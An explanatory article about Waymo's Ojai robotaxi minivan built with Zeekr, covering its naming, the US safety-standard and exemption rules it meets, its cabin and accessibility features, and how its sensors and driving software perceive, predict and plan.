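# The Waymo Ojai, a robotaxi minivan built with Zeekr

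## What did Waymo unveil at CES in January 2026?

The American self-driving company Waymo named its battery-electric minivan the Ojai (pronounced "oh-hi") on 7 January 2026 at CES, the annual consumer technology show in Las Vegas. The van carries passengers without a human driver. Zeekr, a Chinese car brand, builds it in Ningbo. Waymo then installs the sensors, computer and self-driving software at a factory in Mesa, Arizona.

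The van Waymo showed at CES was close to the version riders would get and still had a steering wheel. The company planned to open it to the public before the end of 2026. *Waymo Unveils Updated 'Ojai' Robotaxi Minivan Built In Collaboration With Zeekr* (Shaikh, 2026) reports that Waymo was already testing the van in the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Phoenix and Las Vegas. That list was probably incomplete, because in *Waymo's New Zeekr Cab Has A Real Name*, George (2026) mentions a colleague who had been seeing the vans around San Diego since November.

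George expected the vans to reach Dallas, Denver, Las Vegas, Miami, Houston and other cities during 2026. Waymo's spokesman, Chris Bonelli, would not tell him which city would come first, but said that Waymo wanted to add more than 20 cities that year to the five where it operated, and that "we will need all the vehicles we can get deployed." By February, Waymo's employees were riding in the van with nobody at the wheel, and the first members of the public followed in the middle of the year.

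### What was new

The van was already known before CES 2026. Waymo and Zeekr's parent company, Geely, had announced the partnership in December 2021. In August 2024, Waymo (2024) presented the sixth generation of its self-driving system, which it was already testing on public roads, and the motoring press identified the vehicle carrying it as Zeekr's. At CES in January 2025, the van got its first public name, the Zeekr RT, and Zeekr (2025) promised to start delivering mass-produced RTs to Waymo within the year for more testing.

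At the 2026 event, Waymo introduced a new name for the van and what Shaikh calls an "updated version" of it. Shaikh lists no changes from the 2025 vehicle. Its 13 cameras, six radars and four lidars (which measure distance with laser light) matched the sensor count Waymo had published in August 2024.

By the show, the timetable had become more definite, while the hardware had changed less. When Waymo (2021) announced the partnership, it expected to introduce the vehicles "in the years to come." In January 2025, Zeekr referred to "a future public robotaxi launch." A year later, Waymo committed to a launch in 2026. Waymo has continued to change the van since the show, and in October 2026 it announced a silver version with new seats, rear armrests and a wireless phone charger.

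### The companies

Waymo began in 2009 as the Google Self-Driving Car Project. Google made it a separate company in 2016 under Alphabet, which owns both. Waymo runs a ride-hailing service rather than selling cars. Customers order trips through an app, as with Uber, and Shaikh reports that Waymo completed more than 14 million paid rides in 2025. Its vehicles had driven nearly 200 million miles with no human at the wheel by February 2026, and more than 270 million by the end of June.

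Waymo seeks funding from outside investors as well as from its parent company, Alphabet. At the time of the show, it was reportedly trying to raise more than $10 billion at a valuation above $100 billion.

Zeekr delivered its first cars in October 2021, two months before Waymo announced the partnership, and had delivered more than 420,000 by January 2025. It sells premium electric cars and has research and design centres in Ningbo, Hangzhou, Shanghai and Gothenburg, Sweden. Americans cannot buy a Zeekr, because tariffs and other restrictions keep Chinese cars off the US consumer market.

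Zeekr is part of Geely, a group many Western readers know best as the majority owner of Volvo Cars. Geely's holding company, Zhejiang Geely, is based in Hangzhou and chaired by Li Shufu. Zeekr had its own listing on the New York Stock Exchange in January 2025, but by May 2026 Bloomberg's *Waymo to Deploy Robotaxi Built With Zeekr to Expand Public Rides* (2026) described it as an arm of Geely Automobile Holdings, the group's carmaking company.

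### Why Waymo dropped the name Zeekr

The van is named after Ojai, a small town in the hills north-west of Los Angeles. Bonelli told George that Waymo chose the name because American consumers are not especially familiar with the Zeekr brand. When Waymo invited the van's first public riders in May 2026, its *Same Driver, new vehicle* (2026) likened the van to the town, calling it "an oasis on wheels."

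Some commentators suspected another motive for the new name. In CleanTechnica's *Waymo Zeekr A No-Go, Waymo Ojai A Go*, Zachary Shahan supposed that Waymo was uneasy about a public link to a Chinese carmaker and preferred one to a pleasant place in California. In February, *Waymo Renames Its New Driverless Cars*, in the conservative Washington Free Beacon, argued more harshly that the new name obscures Zeekr's ties to the Chinese Communist Party. It noted that the change came while members of Congress were pressing Waymo about China, and quoted a Business Insider report that called the removal of Zeekr's name a "deliberate step."

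This second motive is an inference, since neither article cites a document or anyone at Waymo giving the Chinese connection as a reason. The word "deliberate" doesn't settle much either, because Waymo's own explanation also describes a deliberate choice. Bonelli told a reporter at the launch that Zeekr makes the vans in China, which makes it less likely that Waymo meant to hide the manufacturer.

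Waymo's own writing provides some circumstantial support. Its 2021 announcement named Geely in the headline and Zeekr in the text. Its February 2026 post on the sixth-generation system names neither company, and calls the two vehicles that will carry the system the Ojai and the Hyundai Ioniq 5, including the maker's name only for the second. The May 2026 invitation to riders also leaves out Zeekr. But Waymo would have written the same way if it simply thought its customers knew Hyundai and had never heard of Zeekr, and it may well have had both motives.

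### What "robotaxi" and "Level 4" mean

A robotaxi is a car that carries paying passengers with no human driver. It differs in kind from the driver-assistance features in many private cars, which steer and brake while a person remains responsible for watching the road. The usual way to state the difference is a scale from SAE International, a standards body for vehicle engineers, which has six levels:

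- At Levels 0 to 2 a human drives, with more or less help. A Level 2 car can steer and control its speed at the same time, but the person must supervise it constantly.
- At Level 3 the system does all the driving under certain conditions, and the person must take over when the system requests it.
- At Level 4 the system does all the driving under certain conditions and also handles its own failures. If it cannot continue, it brings the car to a reasonably safe stop without anyone's help.
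- At Level 5 the system can drive wherever and whenever a competent human could.

Waymo's service operates at Level 4. A robotaxi needs at least Level 4 because at Level 3 a person must be ready to take over driving, which a passenger in the back seat cannot do.

Engineers call these "certain conditions" the operational design domain, which can include the area, the types of road, the time of day and the weather. In October 2026, for example, Waymo's service area in Las Vegas covered 24 square miles. Snow has been another limit, and one aim of the sixth-generation system is to handle more of it so that Waymo can work in colder cities.

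Stopping safely can also cause problems. Shortly before CES, a blackout in San Francisco knocked out traffic lights, and George says scores of Waymo's cars sat idle in the streets. A human driver would normally have treated the dark junctions as stop signs and moved on. Bonelli said Waymo was improving both its software and its operations in response.

Level 4 describes what the system can do, so a Level 4 vehicle can still have a steering wheel and pedals, as the Ojai does. A trained employee can sit at the wheel during tests.

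### The base vehicle and the Waymo Driver

The Waymo Driver is Waymo's self-driving system, made up of sensors, a computer and software. Waymo (2026) describes its business as "building a Driver and not a vehicle," and leaves the vehicle to carmakers.

Zeekr builds the Ojai as what Waymo calls a base vehicle, a complete, drivable van with its body, motor, battery, brakes, seats and doors. Waymo works with Zeekr beforehand so that the van is ready to take the self-driving equipment. Zeekr then ships the van to the United States, and Waymo installs the Driver in Arizona. George notes that the van shares a lot of hardware with Zeekr's other models, although Zeekr makes this version only for Waymo.

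Waymo's statements keep the two halves of the vehicle separate because the company relies on this division whenever politicians ask about China. Its chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, told a US senator in February 2026 that the vans arrive with "no smarts, no connectivity," according to the Washington Free Beacon. Whether that assurance is enough depends on rules about particular components as well as on who assembles them.

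The arrangement also lets Waymo change the Driver and the vehicle at different times. The fifth-generation Driver runs on the Jaguar I-Pace, an electric crossover, and the sixth made its debut on the Ojai. Waymo also plans to put the sixth on the Hyundai Ioniq 5, with the sensors rearranged to fit its shape. It expects much of the software to carry over, because each generation learns from driving that earlier ones have done. In 2024 Waymo predicted that this would let the sixth generation start driving without a human at the wheel in about half the usual time.

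### The cars that came before

Waymo's earlier robotaxis began as ordinary consumer cars. From 2017 it used the Chrysler Pacifica Hybrid minivan. In 2023 it retired the Pacificas, along with the fourth-generation Driver they carried, and moved to an all-electric fleet of Jaguar I-Paces. It used the I-Paces for almost all of its expansion into Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta.

By CES, the I-Pace was an old design, and Waymo had only about 1,000 more on order. Waymo planned to enter 20 cities in a year, so it needed cheaper vehicles from another source. Bonelli told George that the sixth-generation system uses fewer than half as many cameras as the I-Pace, which cuts the cost and makes the vehicles simpler to produce. In February, Waymo said it was beginning to scale up its Arizona factory towards a capacity of tens of thousands of vehicles a year.

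Most of these reasons explain why Waymo wanted a new Driver and more cars, but not why it wanted this van. Waymo still converts ordinary cars, including the Ioniq 5, a consumer model. InsideEVs' *Waymo Says Its Next-Gen Ojai Robotaxis Are Ready For Prime Time* describes the Ojai as a heavily modified Zeekr and a move towards purpose-built vehicles. The reasons for choosing it have more to do with passengers. In 2021 Waymo was already asking for a flat floor, a low step, generous headroom and legroom, and a wide side opening with no central pillar. Jaguar designed the I-Pace for owners who drive it, and it offers little of that.

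The Ojai may also charge faster, which matters because a robotaxi earns nothing while plugged in. George cites reports of an 800-volt electrical system, which would be a clear improvement on the I-Pace, but Waymo had not confirmed this at the show.

Waymo's Jaguar I-Paces will stay in service for now. Bonelli said that the I-Paces, including those still on order, had hundreds of thousands of miles of service left. He expected Zeekrs and Hyundais to outnumber them eventually, with all three models operating side by side in some cities.

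## How was the van designed, and why does it have a steering wheel?

The Ojai probably has a steering wheel for legal reasons. US safety standards are still written for vehicles with human drivers, and a van with the usual controls can meet them without special permission. The prototype that photographers spotted during testing in spring 2022 had a steering wheel. Zeekr showed a concept without one later that year, but the van that now carries passengers has one.

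### From the partnership to production

Waymo and Geely released three teaser images of the van when they announced their partnership on 28 December 2021. Geely's subsidiary in Gothenburg, Sweden, handled the engineering. It was then called China Euro Vehicle Technology and is now Zeekr Technology Europe. By March 2022 the motoring press had pictures of a prototype on winter tests in Sweden, with a driver and a passenger aboard.

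On 17 November 2022 Zeekr unveiled the M-Vision, a concept car that previewed the robotaxi. It had a capsule-shaped body, a low floor and no steering wheel. Zeekr said that mass production would begin in 2024, and the first base vehicles came off the line in December of that year. The production van looks much like the concept from outside. The most obvious change is the addition of a driver's seat with a steering wheel and pedals.

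Zeekr also said in 2022 that the van would use a platform called SEA-M. A platform is the set of parts under the body (the floor structure, suspension, motor and battery mountings) that a carmaker reuses across several models. SEA-M is a version of Geely's Sustainable Experience Architecture, which first appeared in the Zeekr 001 in 2021.

The Ojai is built on the same SEA-M platform as the Zeekr Mix, a family van that Zeekr sells only in China. The Mix is 4,688 mm long, and about 64% of that length (3,008 mm) lies between the front and rear axles, the same proportion as in the Ojai. Placing the wheels near the corners leaves more length for people, which is how both vans fit a large cabin into a fairly short body. The Mix's floor is 350 mm off the ground, and its ceiling is 1,350 mm above the floor. The Ojai's figures may differ, but the Mix gives a fair idea of the shape.

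Neither van has a central pillar between the front and rear doors. In the Mix, this leaves an opening 1,480 mm wide. The pillar normally helps protect people when another car hits the side, so Zeekr reinforced the Mix's doors with ultra-high-strength steel. China's crash-test programme, C-NCAP, gave the Mix 94.85% for occupant protection in 2024. That result doesn't apply to the Ojai, which has a different body and has to meet American rules.

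Engadget's *Ojai is Waymo's new driverless vehicle* calls the van Waymo's first purpose-built robotaxi. The cabin and much of the body are purpose-built, but the underlying platform is less so, because the van shares it with Zeekr's Mix. Sharing the platform presumably saved Zeekr a good deal of engineering. The Mix itself has sold in small numbers, with 1,633 sold in China in 2024 and 1,290 in 2025.

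### How a car becomes legal to sell in the United States

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), part of the Transportation Department, writes the Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards (FMVSS), the US rules on vehicle equipment and crash protection. Manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet these standards, and no federal agency has to confirm this before a new model goes on sale. NHTSA oversees the system afterwards and investigates when a certified vehicle appears to fall short.

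The manufacturer's certificate matters because federal law, as published on govinfo, forbids anyone to make for sale, sell or import a vehicle that doesn't meet a standard in force, with some exceptions. The import rule applies to the Ojai because its base vehicle comes from China.

Several of the standards describe equipment that only a human driver would use. The plainest example is FMVSS 135, on brakes. Rivers (2026), in *Tesla Swears Cybercab Meets Federal Safety Standards*, quotes its requirement that the "service brakes shall be activated by means of a foot control." It is hard to see how a car without a brake pedal meets that requirement. Other standards deal with mirrors, and with turn signals that cancel when the steering wheel turns back.

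The standards don't cover every control, though. NHTSA has confirmed that they don't require an accelerator pedal, according to *DOT ready to put the brakes on brake pedal requirement* (Cannon, 2026).

### Exemptions and the cap of 2,500

A company that wants to sell a vehicle that doesn't meet a standard can apply for an exemption under a regulation called Part 555. According to NHTSA's *Part 555 Guidance and Enhanced Application Instructions*, an exemption lasts two or three years and must rest on at least one of four grounds in the statute, such as economic hardship or the development of new safety or low-emission features.

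A robotaxi maker would naturally apply for an exemption on the ground of equal safety, by sending NHTSA a detailed analysis showing that the vehicle is, overall, at least as safe as vehicles without an exemption. For example, a car with no brake pedal might qualify if it stops in as short a distance as a car with one.

The statute also limits hardship exemptions to companies that make no more than 10,000 vehicles a year. An exemption on any other ground can cover at most 2,500 vehicles sold in the United States in any 12-month period, according to the text on govinfo. That is far below the capacity Waymo plans for its Arizona factory. If the Ojai needed an exemption, building up a fleet of 10,000 would take four years, and the exemption would need to be renewed during that time.

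### Zoox: from self-certification to an exemption

Zoox, a robotaxi company owned by Amazon, makes a symmetrical vehicle that can drive in either direction and has no steering wheel, pedals or mirrors. In July 2022 Zoox certified that the vehicle met the existing standards. NHTSA doubted this and opened an investigation. Axios' *Tesla's Cybercab triggers regulatory game of chicken* (2026) describes a standoff of about two years, which ended when Zoox said it would seek an exemption from them.

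In August 2025 NHTSA gave Zoox permission to run its existing vehicles as a demonstration and closed the investigation. One of NHTSA's conditions banned paid transport, so Zoox could carry the public in Las Vegas and San Francisco only for free.

The commercial exemption took effect on 31 July 2026 and runs for two years. NHTSA (2026) released Zoox from certain requirements in eight standards, which cover:

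- windscreen defrosting, and windscreen wiping and washing
- lamps and reflectors
- rear visibility
- brakes
- protection when occupants strike the interior
- window glass
- protection of occupants in a crash

None of these standards is specifically about steering. Much of the list concerns what a driver needs to see and how a driver brakes, so the missing steering wheel, though more noticeable, may be a smaller legal problem than the missing pedal and mirrors.

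Zoox may deploy up to 2,500 vehicles a year. It also needs Operational Authorizations, which NHTSA can widen as the technology matures. NHTSA changed another rule at the same time so that an exemption can cover vehicles built before it was granted. That helped Zoox, which already had a demonstration fleet of 105 vehicles. Zoox started charging for rides in Las Vegas on 10 August, and people there have been able to book its vehicles through Uber since 16 November.

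Zoox's exemption doesn't mean that NHTSA judged its software to drive well. In the ruling, quoted in Axios' *Zoox's regulatory win is a win for Tesla, too* (2026), NHTSA noted that no federal performance requirements exist for a system that replaces the driver, and that it has no authority to demand a higher level of safety when deciding on an exemption. Cathy Chase, the president of Advocates for Highway Safety, told Axios that there seemed to be "a finger on the scale" in favour of mass deployment.

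The Ojai's certification covers the van's brakes, lights and crash protection, but it isn't evidence of how the Waymo Driver behaves in traffic.

### Tesla: the Cybercab's disputed certificate

Tesla's Cybercab is a two-seat robotaxi without a steering wheel, pedals or mirrors. Tesla put a small number into commercial service in Austin, Texas, on 3 September 2026. The company told NHTSA that the cars comply with every applicable standard and so need no exemption, an argument that Zoox had abandoned.

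On the day of the launch, NHTSA opened an investigation into how Tesla decided which standards were "applicable" to the Cybercab. In *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026), the agency put the number of vehicles at about 1,000 and said it would consider how much Tesla had relied on deciding that some standards don't apply.

A week later NHTSA sent Tesla 21 requests for information, which the company had to answer under oath. Rivers reports that NHTSA wants to know how the car meets the foot-control rule, and whether Tesla fitted temporary controls to certify it. If Tesla did, it may have broken a separate rule against disabling required safety equipment. That rule would presumably also stop Waymo from certifying the Ojai with a wheel and pedals and then removing the pedals in Arizona.

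Tesla asked for eight more weeks to reply and got until 30 October. It marked its entire reply as confidential business information, so its legal reasoning is still not public. In early November, the Cybercab was carrying passengers based on Tesla's own certificate while NHTSA was still examining whether that certificate was sound.

If Tesla's interpretation is right, it can build as many Cybercabs as it likes, while Zoox can build only 2,500 vehicles a year. Axios reads Tesla's decision as a bet that either its interpretation will stand or the government will change the rules before the dispute matters. Tesla's engineering chief, Lars Moravy, said of NHTSA on an earnings call, "I feel like we have a partner there." The agency was more reserved in public, saying that existing standards stay in force until it has finished replacing them.

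### What the Transportation Department is changing

The Transportation Department has been working on both the exemptions and the standards. In April 2025 it opened its exemption programme for demonstrations and research to vehicles built in the United States, and in June 2025 it announced a faster process for Part 555. In June 2026 NHTSA dropped AV STEP, a planned voluntary scheme in which companies would have reported on their self-driving operations and made some of that information public in exchange for possible exemptions. According to Crowell & Moring's *NHTSA Proposes Updates to Federal Brake Standards for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), industry groups thought the reporting too burdensome, while the National Safety Council wanted the scheme to be compulsory. NHTSA concluded that few companies would join.

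Changing the standards would matter more, because a vehicle that meets them needs no exemption and faces no cap. The NHTSA proposal closest to the Ojai's case, also from June 2026, would drop the requirements for a foot brake and a hand- or foot-operated parking brake in vehicles with no manual driving controls. An on-board system would have to operate the brakes, so a company could not rely solely on signals from outside the vehicle.

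The required stopping distances would stay the same, but NHTSA would need a new way to measure them. The measurement normally starts when the driver presses the brake pedal, but in a car without a pedal it would start when the self-driving system sends the electronic command to brake.

NHTSA later extended the deadline for public comment on the proposal by 30 days, from late July to late August. The agency has also proposed changes to the standards on gear selection, windscreen defrosting and wiping, and tyre labels. NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Cuts Red Tape to Safely Fast-Track Automated Vehicle Innovation* lists other standards the agency intends to revise, including those on controls and displays, lighting, mirrors and electronic stability control. By September 2026, NHTSA was working on eight sets of changes and hoped to complete them "in the coming months."

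Transport Topics reported that it was unclear whether regulators would also change the rules on steering wheels. Uncertainty about how the rules would apply was one reason General Motors stopped work in 2024 on the Origin, a robotaxi without some of the usual manual controls.

The brake proposal would not relax any requirements for the Ojai as Zeekr builds it now. NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Launches Commonsense Updates to Brake Pedal Requirements for AVs* specifies that a self-driving vehicle with manual controls must still meet all existing requirements. Waymo would benefit only if it ordered a version of the van without manual controls.

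### Why Waymo kept the wheel

Given this history, keeping the steering wheel looks like the cautious choice. While Zeekr was preparing the van for production, Zoox was in a dispute with NHTSA and General Motors was giving up on the Origin. A van with ordinary controls avoided both the certification dispute and the limit on the number of vehicles.

Waymo may have had reasons besides the law to include a steering wheel. Its autonomous specialists, the employees who supervise tests from the driver's seat, need a wheel and a brake pedal whatever NHTSA decides. Manual controls also let staff easily move a van that has stopped in the wrong place. Waymo might well have kept the controls on its first few thousand vans even if the standards hadn't required them.

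The Ojai has five seats, two in front and three behind. Because it keeps the driver's controls, passengers may not use the driver's seat, so it can carry four people, one of them in the front passenger seat.

### Three recalls of one van

In February 2025, two months after production began, Zeekr recalled a single van three times because the vehicle did not meet several Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards (FMVSS).

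- For the first recall, Zeekr fitted a physical stop to the rail of the passenger seat. The fault was presumably that the seat could slide too far.
- For the second, it updated the van's software.
- For the third, it fitted new chutes at the C-pillars, the roof supports behind the rear doors. These may be the parts that guide a curtain airbag as it inflates, though that is a guess from their name and position.

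A manufacturer has to correct a certified vehicle even if it has delivered only one. The recalls show that Zeekr was treating the van as an ordinary car that had to comply with the rules, rather than as an experiment exempt from them. They are weak evidence about the vans in service now, because they concerned one early vehicle and came over a year before the first public rides.

### The finished van

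The Ojai has about the same footprint as the Jaguar I-Pace, but it is taller inside and easier to step into. Its doors slide apart, and Waymo compares them to elevator doors. The step is low, the floor is completely flat, and passengers have charging ports.

Three LED screens let riders change the temperature and the music. Waymo used to show the same picture on every screen, but the Ojai's screens vary depending on where riders sit. Waymo's *Say hi to new Ojai in-car experience* gives the example of a lone rider in the right rear seat, who gets the full controls on the nearest screen while the other two show trip progress or what is playing. The Calm Mode setting dims the screen and leaves only minimal trip information.

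The van also has a voice assistant based on Gemini, Google's AI model. Riders press an icon to turn it on, then can ask it to set the air conditioning, explain something about the journey or find a nearby coffee shop. Waymo has kept it separate from the driving system. Gemini can pass on a request to pull over, but it can't otherwise steer, stop or reroute the van, and it has no access to live driving data. Waymo introduced the assistant in beta and said it would add more features.

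Certification documents filed with NHTSA list a 268-horsepower (200 kW) electric motor with 252 pound-feet of torque and a 93 kWh lithium-ion battery. The motor drives the rear wheels and is less powerful than the Mix's 310 kW motor, which seems reasonable for a van that operates in city traffic. The battery's capacity falls between those of the Mix's two options, 76 and about 102 kWh. Waymo has not published an official range. The Mix's range figures are a poor substitute because they come from a Chinese test cycle and a van without Waymo's computer and sensors, which draw power from the battery.

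Reports differ on whether the Ojai's battery runs at 400 or 800 volts. Some predict 800 volts, which the Mix uses. Others give 400 volts for at least the earlier vans and attribute the figure to Waymo's instructions for emergency crews. Both may be right if Zeekr changed the battery during production.

The battery's voltage affects how long the van is off the road to charge. Charging power is voltage multiplied by current, so at the same current an 800-volt battery takes in energy twice as fast as a 400-volt one. Zeekr says the smaller battery in the 800-volt Mix can go from 10% to 80% in ten and a half minutes on a powerful enough charger. The voltage also matters to firefighters who may have to cut into a damaged van, and Waymo publishes an emergency response guide specifically for the Ojai.

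### Accessibility

Waymo says it developed the van over several years with input from riders and "community partners." For disabled passengers, it lists braille embedded in the cabin, controls that work with screen readers (software that reads text and buttons aloud for blind people), and a handle built into the seat to hold while getting in and out. The low step and flat floor should also help many of these passengers, as well as anyone with a suitcase or a pushchair.

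These features suit blind passengers and people who can walk a little, but not someone who must stay in a wheelchair during the trip. That person needs a ramp or lift, room to turn, and fastenings for the chair, and Waymo's description of the Ojai mentions none of them. A flat floor makes a van easier to convert for wheelchair use, but even a low step is enough to stop a powered wheelchair. Without a driver to help, boarding is also harder for someone who can transfer to a seat but can't fold and load the chair alone.

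Disability organisations do not appear to have published an assessment of the Ojai, so there is little independent evidence of how well the braille, screen-reader support and handle work in practice. In Washington, DC, Councilmember Charles Allen, who chairs the committee on transportation, has a bill on self-driving vehicles. A revised version dated 9 November 2026 would set a deadline for making them wheelchair accessible, according to *DC Ties Robotaxis to Rideshare Drivers’ Right to Organize* (Rogers, 2026). If this version passes, Waymo would need an adapted Ojai or a different vehicle to serve wheelchair users in the city.

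## How does the Ojai sense the road and drive itself?

In Arizona, Waymo fits Zeekr's van with cameras, lidars, radars, microphones and a computer. The sensors send data to the computer, where software locates everything nearby, predicts how other road users will move over the next several seconds, chooses a path and sends commands to the steering, motor and brakes. Waymo's co-chief executive, Dmitri Dolgov, said on the podcast Cheeky Pint in March 2026 that no real-time part of the driving needs the cloud. Waymo uses the cloud for jobs such as checking whether the last passenger left a phone behind.

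Dolgov also said that the software is much the same as on the fifth generation, so Waymo's papers and posts about that software are a fair guide to the Ojai, even when they don't mention the van.

### From 40 sensors to 23

The sixth-generation Waymo Driver has 17 fewer sensors than the fifth, including 16 fewer cameras, based on figures in Electrek's *Waymo begins fully autonomous ops with 6th-gen Driver, targets 1M weekly rides*.

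| Sensor | Fifth generation (Jaguar I-Pace) | Sixth generation (Ojai) |
|---|---|---|
| Cameras | 29 | 13 |
| Lidars | 5 | 4 |
| Radars | 6 | 6 |
| Total | 40 | 23 |

Seventeen out of 40 is a cut of about 42%. The table leaves out the microphones, because Waymo gives no exact number for them.

Waymo can use fewer cameras partly because each one has a higher resolution. The new cameras have 17 megapixels, and Waymo says it would need more of them if they had 5 or 8. A camera with more pixels can show the same scene in finer detail, or a wider scene in the same detail.

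Some invented but realistic numbers illustrate the trade-off. Suppose a camera produces images with a 3:2 aspect ratio that span 60 degrees from side to side. A person half a metre wide, standing 200 metres away, takes up about 0.14 degrees.

- At 17 megapixels the image is about 5,050 pixels wide, or 84 pixels per degree, and the person covers about 12 pixels.
- At 8 megapixels the image is about 3,460 pixels wide, or 58 pixels per degree, and the person covers about 8 pixels.

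If 8 pixels are enough, Waymo could put a wider lens on the 17-megapixel camera and widen its view to about 87 degrees. Five of these cameras would then cover a full circle with some overlap, while it would take six of the 8-megapixel cameras to cover one.

Judging by these numbers, sharper images probably don't explain the whole drop from 29 cameras to 13. Waymo has also moved more processing onto its own chips, which it says lets it use fewer separate components. Short-range lidars around the van cover some of the same space as the cameras.

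### What each sensor measures

Cameras record colour and fine detail, and they are the only sensors on the van that can read a road sign or distinguish a red light from a green one. But they need an external source of light, and a flat image doesn't directly show how far away things are.

Lidar measures that distance by sending out millions of laser pulses a second and timing each reflection. A pulse takes about 1.3 millionths of a second to reach an object 200 metres away and return. To measure the distance to within a centimetre, the lidar must time the return to within about 67 trillionths of a second. The results form a "point cloud", a 3D picture made of measured points. Waymo's February 2026 post refers to centimetre-scale accuracy, while its *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) claims millimetres. Either would be enough to tell whether a parked car's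 door is opening.

Radar works in a similar way with radio waves, which have a much longer wavelength. It also measures speed directly through the Doppler effect, because waves return at a slightly higher frequency from an approaching car and a slightly lower one from a departing car. This only measures movement towards or away from the sensor. A cyclist crossing straight ahead produces almost no shift, so the software works out sideways movement by comparing positions over time. The Ojai's imaging radar gives a finer picture than ordinary car radar, showing the size of objects as well as their distance and speed.

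The microphones, which Waymo calls external audio receivers, sit around the dome on the roof. The system can compare the sound at different microphones to estimate where a siren is coming from, often before the ambulance is in view. The microphones also pick up the bells at railway crossings. Waymo chose their positions partly to reduce wind noise at high speed.

Waymo says the sensors give overlapping views all around the vehicle, up to 500 metres away, by day and night. That range must depend heavily on the object, since the person in the example above would cover only about 5 pixels at 500 metres and a lorry would cover many more. Waymo also says the new cameras outperform the old ones and the new lidar reaches further. No independent laboratory appears to have published measurements of the sixth-generation sensors.

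### Combining the data

Each type of sensor feeds its own encoder, a neural network that turns raw data into a compact numerical description. The software then combines these descriptions into one account of the scene, which is called sensor fusion. Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think* explains that this includes matching each lidar measurement with the camera pixels that show the same spot. A patch of pixels that looks like a pedestrian then has a measured position in three dimensions.

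The software makes its estimate from all the sensors together, each of which is noisy in its own way. Dolgov stressed that it doesn't build one picture from the cameras and another from the lidar and then compare them, or switch from one sensor to another when the weather changes.

Dolgov's example was a Waymo car edging around a bus that had stopped partly across its lane in San Francisco. The software detected a pedestrian on the far side of the bus, and the car slowed and steered wider before the person stepped out. Dolgov at first suspected a coincidence, since neither lidar nor radar passes through a bus. When he examined the recording, he found that laser pulses from the lidars on the sides of the car had passed under the bus and reflected faintly off the person's moving feet. The incident shows how weak a signal the software can sometimes use, but he picked it because it impressed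 him, so it is little evidence of how often the system does this.

The van also carries a detailed street map, which Waymo treats as one more input. The map helps when visibility is poor, and it means the computer doesn't have to work out the permanent layout of a junction on every trip. The sensors still have to detect whatever the map lacks, such as a temporary stop sign or a new detour.

### Predicting what others will do

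In Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025), the company describes three main parts of its driving software. Two of them interpret the scene and work side by side:

- The sensor fusion encoder works fast. It combines camera, lidar and radar data over time and identifies objects and their positions.
- The driving VLM is slower and handles unusual situations. A VLM, or vision-language model, is an AI model trained on both images and text. Waymo trained this one using Google's Gemini.

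The results from both go to the third part, the world decoder, which predicts how other road users will move and generates possible paths for the van.

Waymo explains the VLM's job with the example of a vehicle on fire ahead. The lane beside it may be physically clear, so software that only measured free space might drive past. The VLM can recognise the fire and signal that the van should take another route or turn around. A police officer directing traffic by hand is a similar case.

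A VLM alone wouldn't be enough because, according to Waymo, such models are too slow for real-time control and too poor at judging where things are. Waymo learned some of this from EMMA, a research model it built on Gemini to turn camera images directly into a driving path. Dolgov said that EMMA drives surprisingly well in ordinary conditions but is "orders of magnitude away" from what a car with no human driver needs.

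*Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning* (Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues, 2025) describes how the prediction can work in Waymo's research models, which may differ from the software in the van. These models predict each road user's next small movement from the movements so far, much as a language model predicts the next word from the words so far.

1. The model receives five seconds of history: the position, direction, speed and size of each road user, the state of the traffic lights, and the shape of the road as a set of line segments.
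2. For each of eight road users, which can include the robotaxi itself, it assigns a probability to every movement in a fixed list of small movements.
3. It draws one movement for each road user according to those probabilities and adds it to the history.
4. It repeats this until it has covered the next 11 seconds.

Each run produces one possible future, and many runs show which futures are likely. If S is the scene at the start and A₁, A₂ and so on are everyone's movements at each step, the probability of a whole future is a product:

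P(A₁, A₂, A₃ … | S) = P(A₁ | S) × P(A₂ | A₁, S) × P(A₃ | A₁, A₂, S) × …

Within a single step, the model treats road users as independent. In a made-up example, if a cyclist has an 80% chance of carrying on and an oncoming car has a 90% chance of slowing, the model gives a 72% chance that both happen. At the next step, it predicts what each will do, taking into account what both have just done. Over many short steps, the model can therefore represent a negotiation in which the cyclist hesitates, the car slows further and the cyclist goes.

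### Choosing and checking a path

Planning uses much the same system as prediction. The model includes the robotaxi among the road users and predicts a path for it that fits the chosen route, keeps the ride comfortable and allows for what the others are likely to do. Waymo's engineers therefore treat prediction and planning as a single task. The way the van begins to merge, for example, may affect whether another driver lets it in.

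A separate safety system, the onboard validation layer, then checks every path the main model proposes against physical limits and traffic laws. It blocks any path that would break a limit or risk a collision. Waymo calls the layer a "hard backstop" and considers it essential because engineers can't fully trace how a large neural network reaches a decision.

The software keeps an explicit list of objects, lanes and signs alongside the learned numerical descriptions, which makes such checks possible. An engineer can use the list to check whether the encoder found every pedestrian in a recorded scene. Waymo's posts don't include figures for how often the validation layer rejects a path or fails to reject a bad one, so outsiders can't easily judge how much safety the layer adds.

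### How the software learned to drive

Waymo starts with one large model of driving, the Waymo Foundation Model, which is too big to run in a vehicle. Engineers adapt it into three large "teacher" models, then train a smaller, faster "student" from each. One student drives, another simulates traffic, and the third, the Critic, reviews recorded driving for mistakes.

Waymo uses "closed-loop" simulation, in which the simulated drivers react if the robotaxi brakes or swerves. Replaying a recording is a poor test because the other cars do what they did on the day, whatever the robotaxi does. Waymo can also train the driving model in the simulator by trial and error, with rewards for good driving and penalties for bad. Waymo (2026) has since added a World Model that generates artificial camera and lidar data for these scenes. In one demonstration, a recording of a real encounter with a wrong-way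 vehicle leads smoothly into a generated continuation.

Waymo says that without a demanding Critic, the driving software would be "grading its own homework," but the Critic descends from the same foundation model as the driver and the simulator. If that model is wrong about something, such as how people behave around an unfamiliar kind of vehicle, all three could share the mistake. Real driving is the main protection against this, along with reports from riders and review by Waymo's staff.

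The 2025 paper gives some idea of how Waymo's software improves with more computing. Baniodeh and colleagues trained their models on 447,000 hours of driving by Waymo's human safety drivers, covering 5.6 million miles. As they used more computing for training, prediction errors fell smoothly and driving in closed-loop simulation improved. With ten times as much computing, the best model size grew only about fourfold, and much of the remaining computing was better used to train on more examples.

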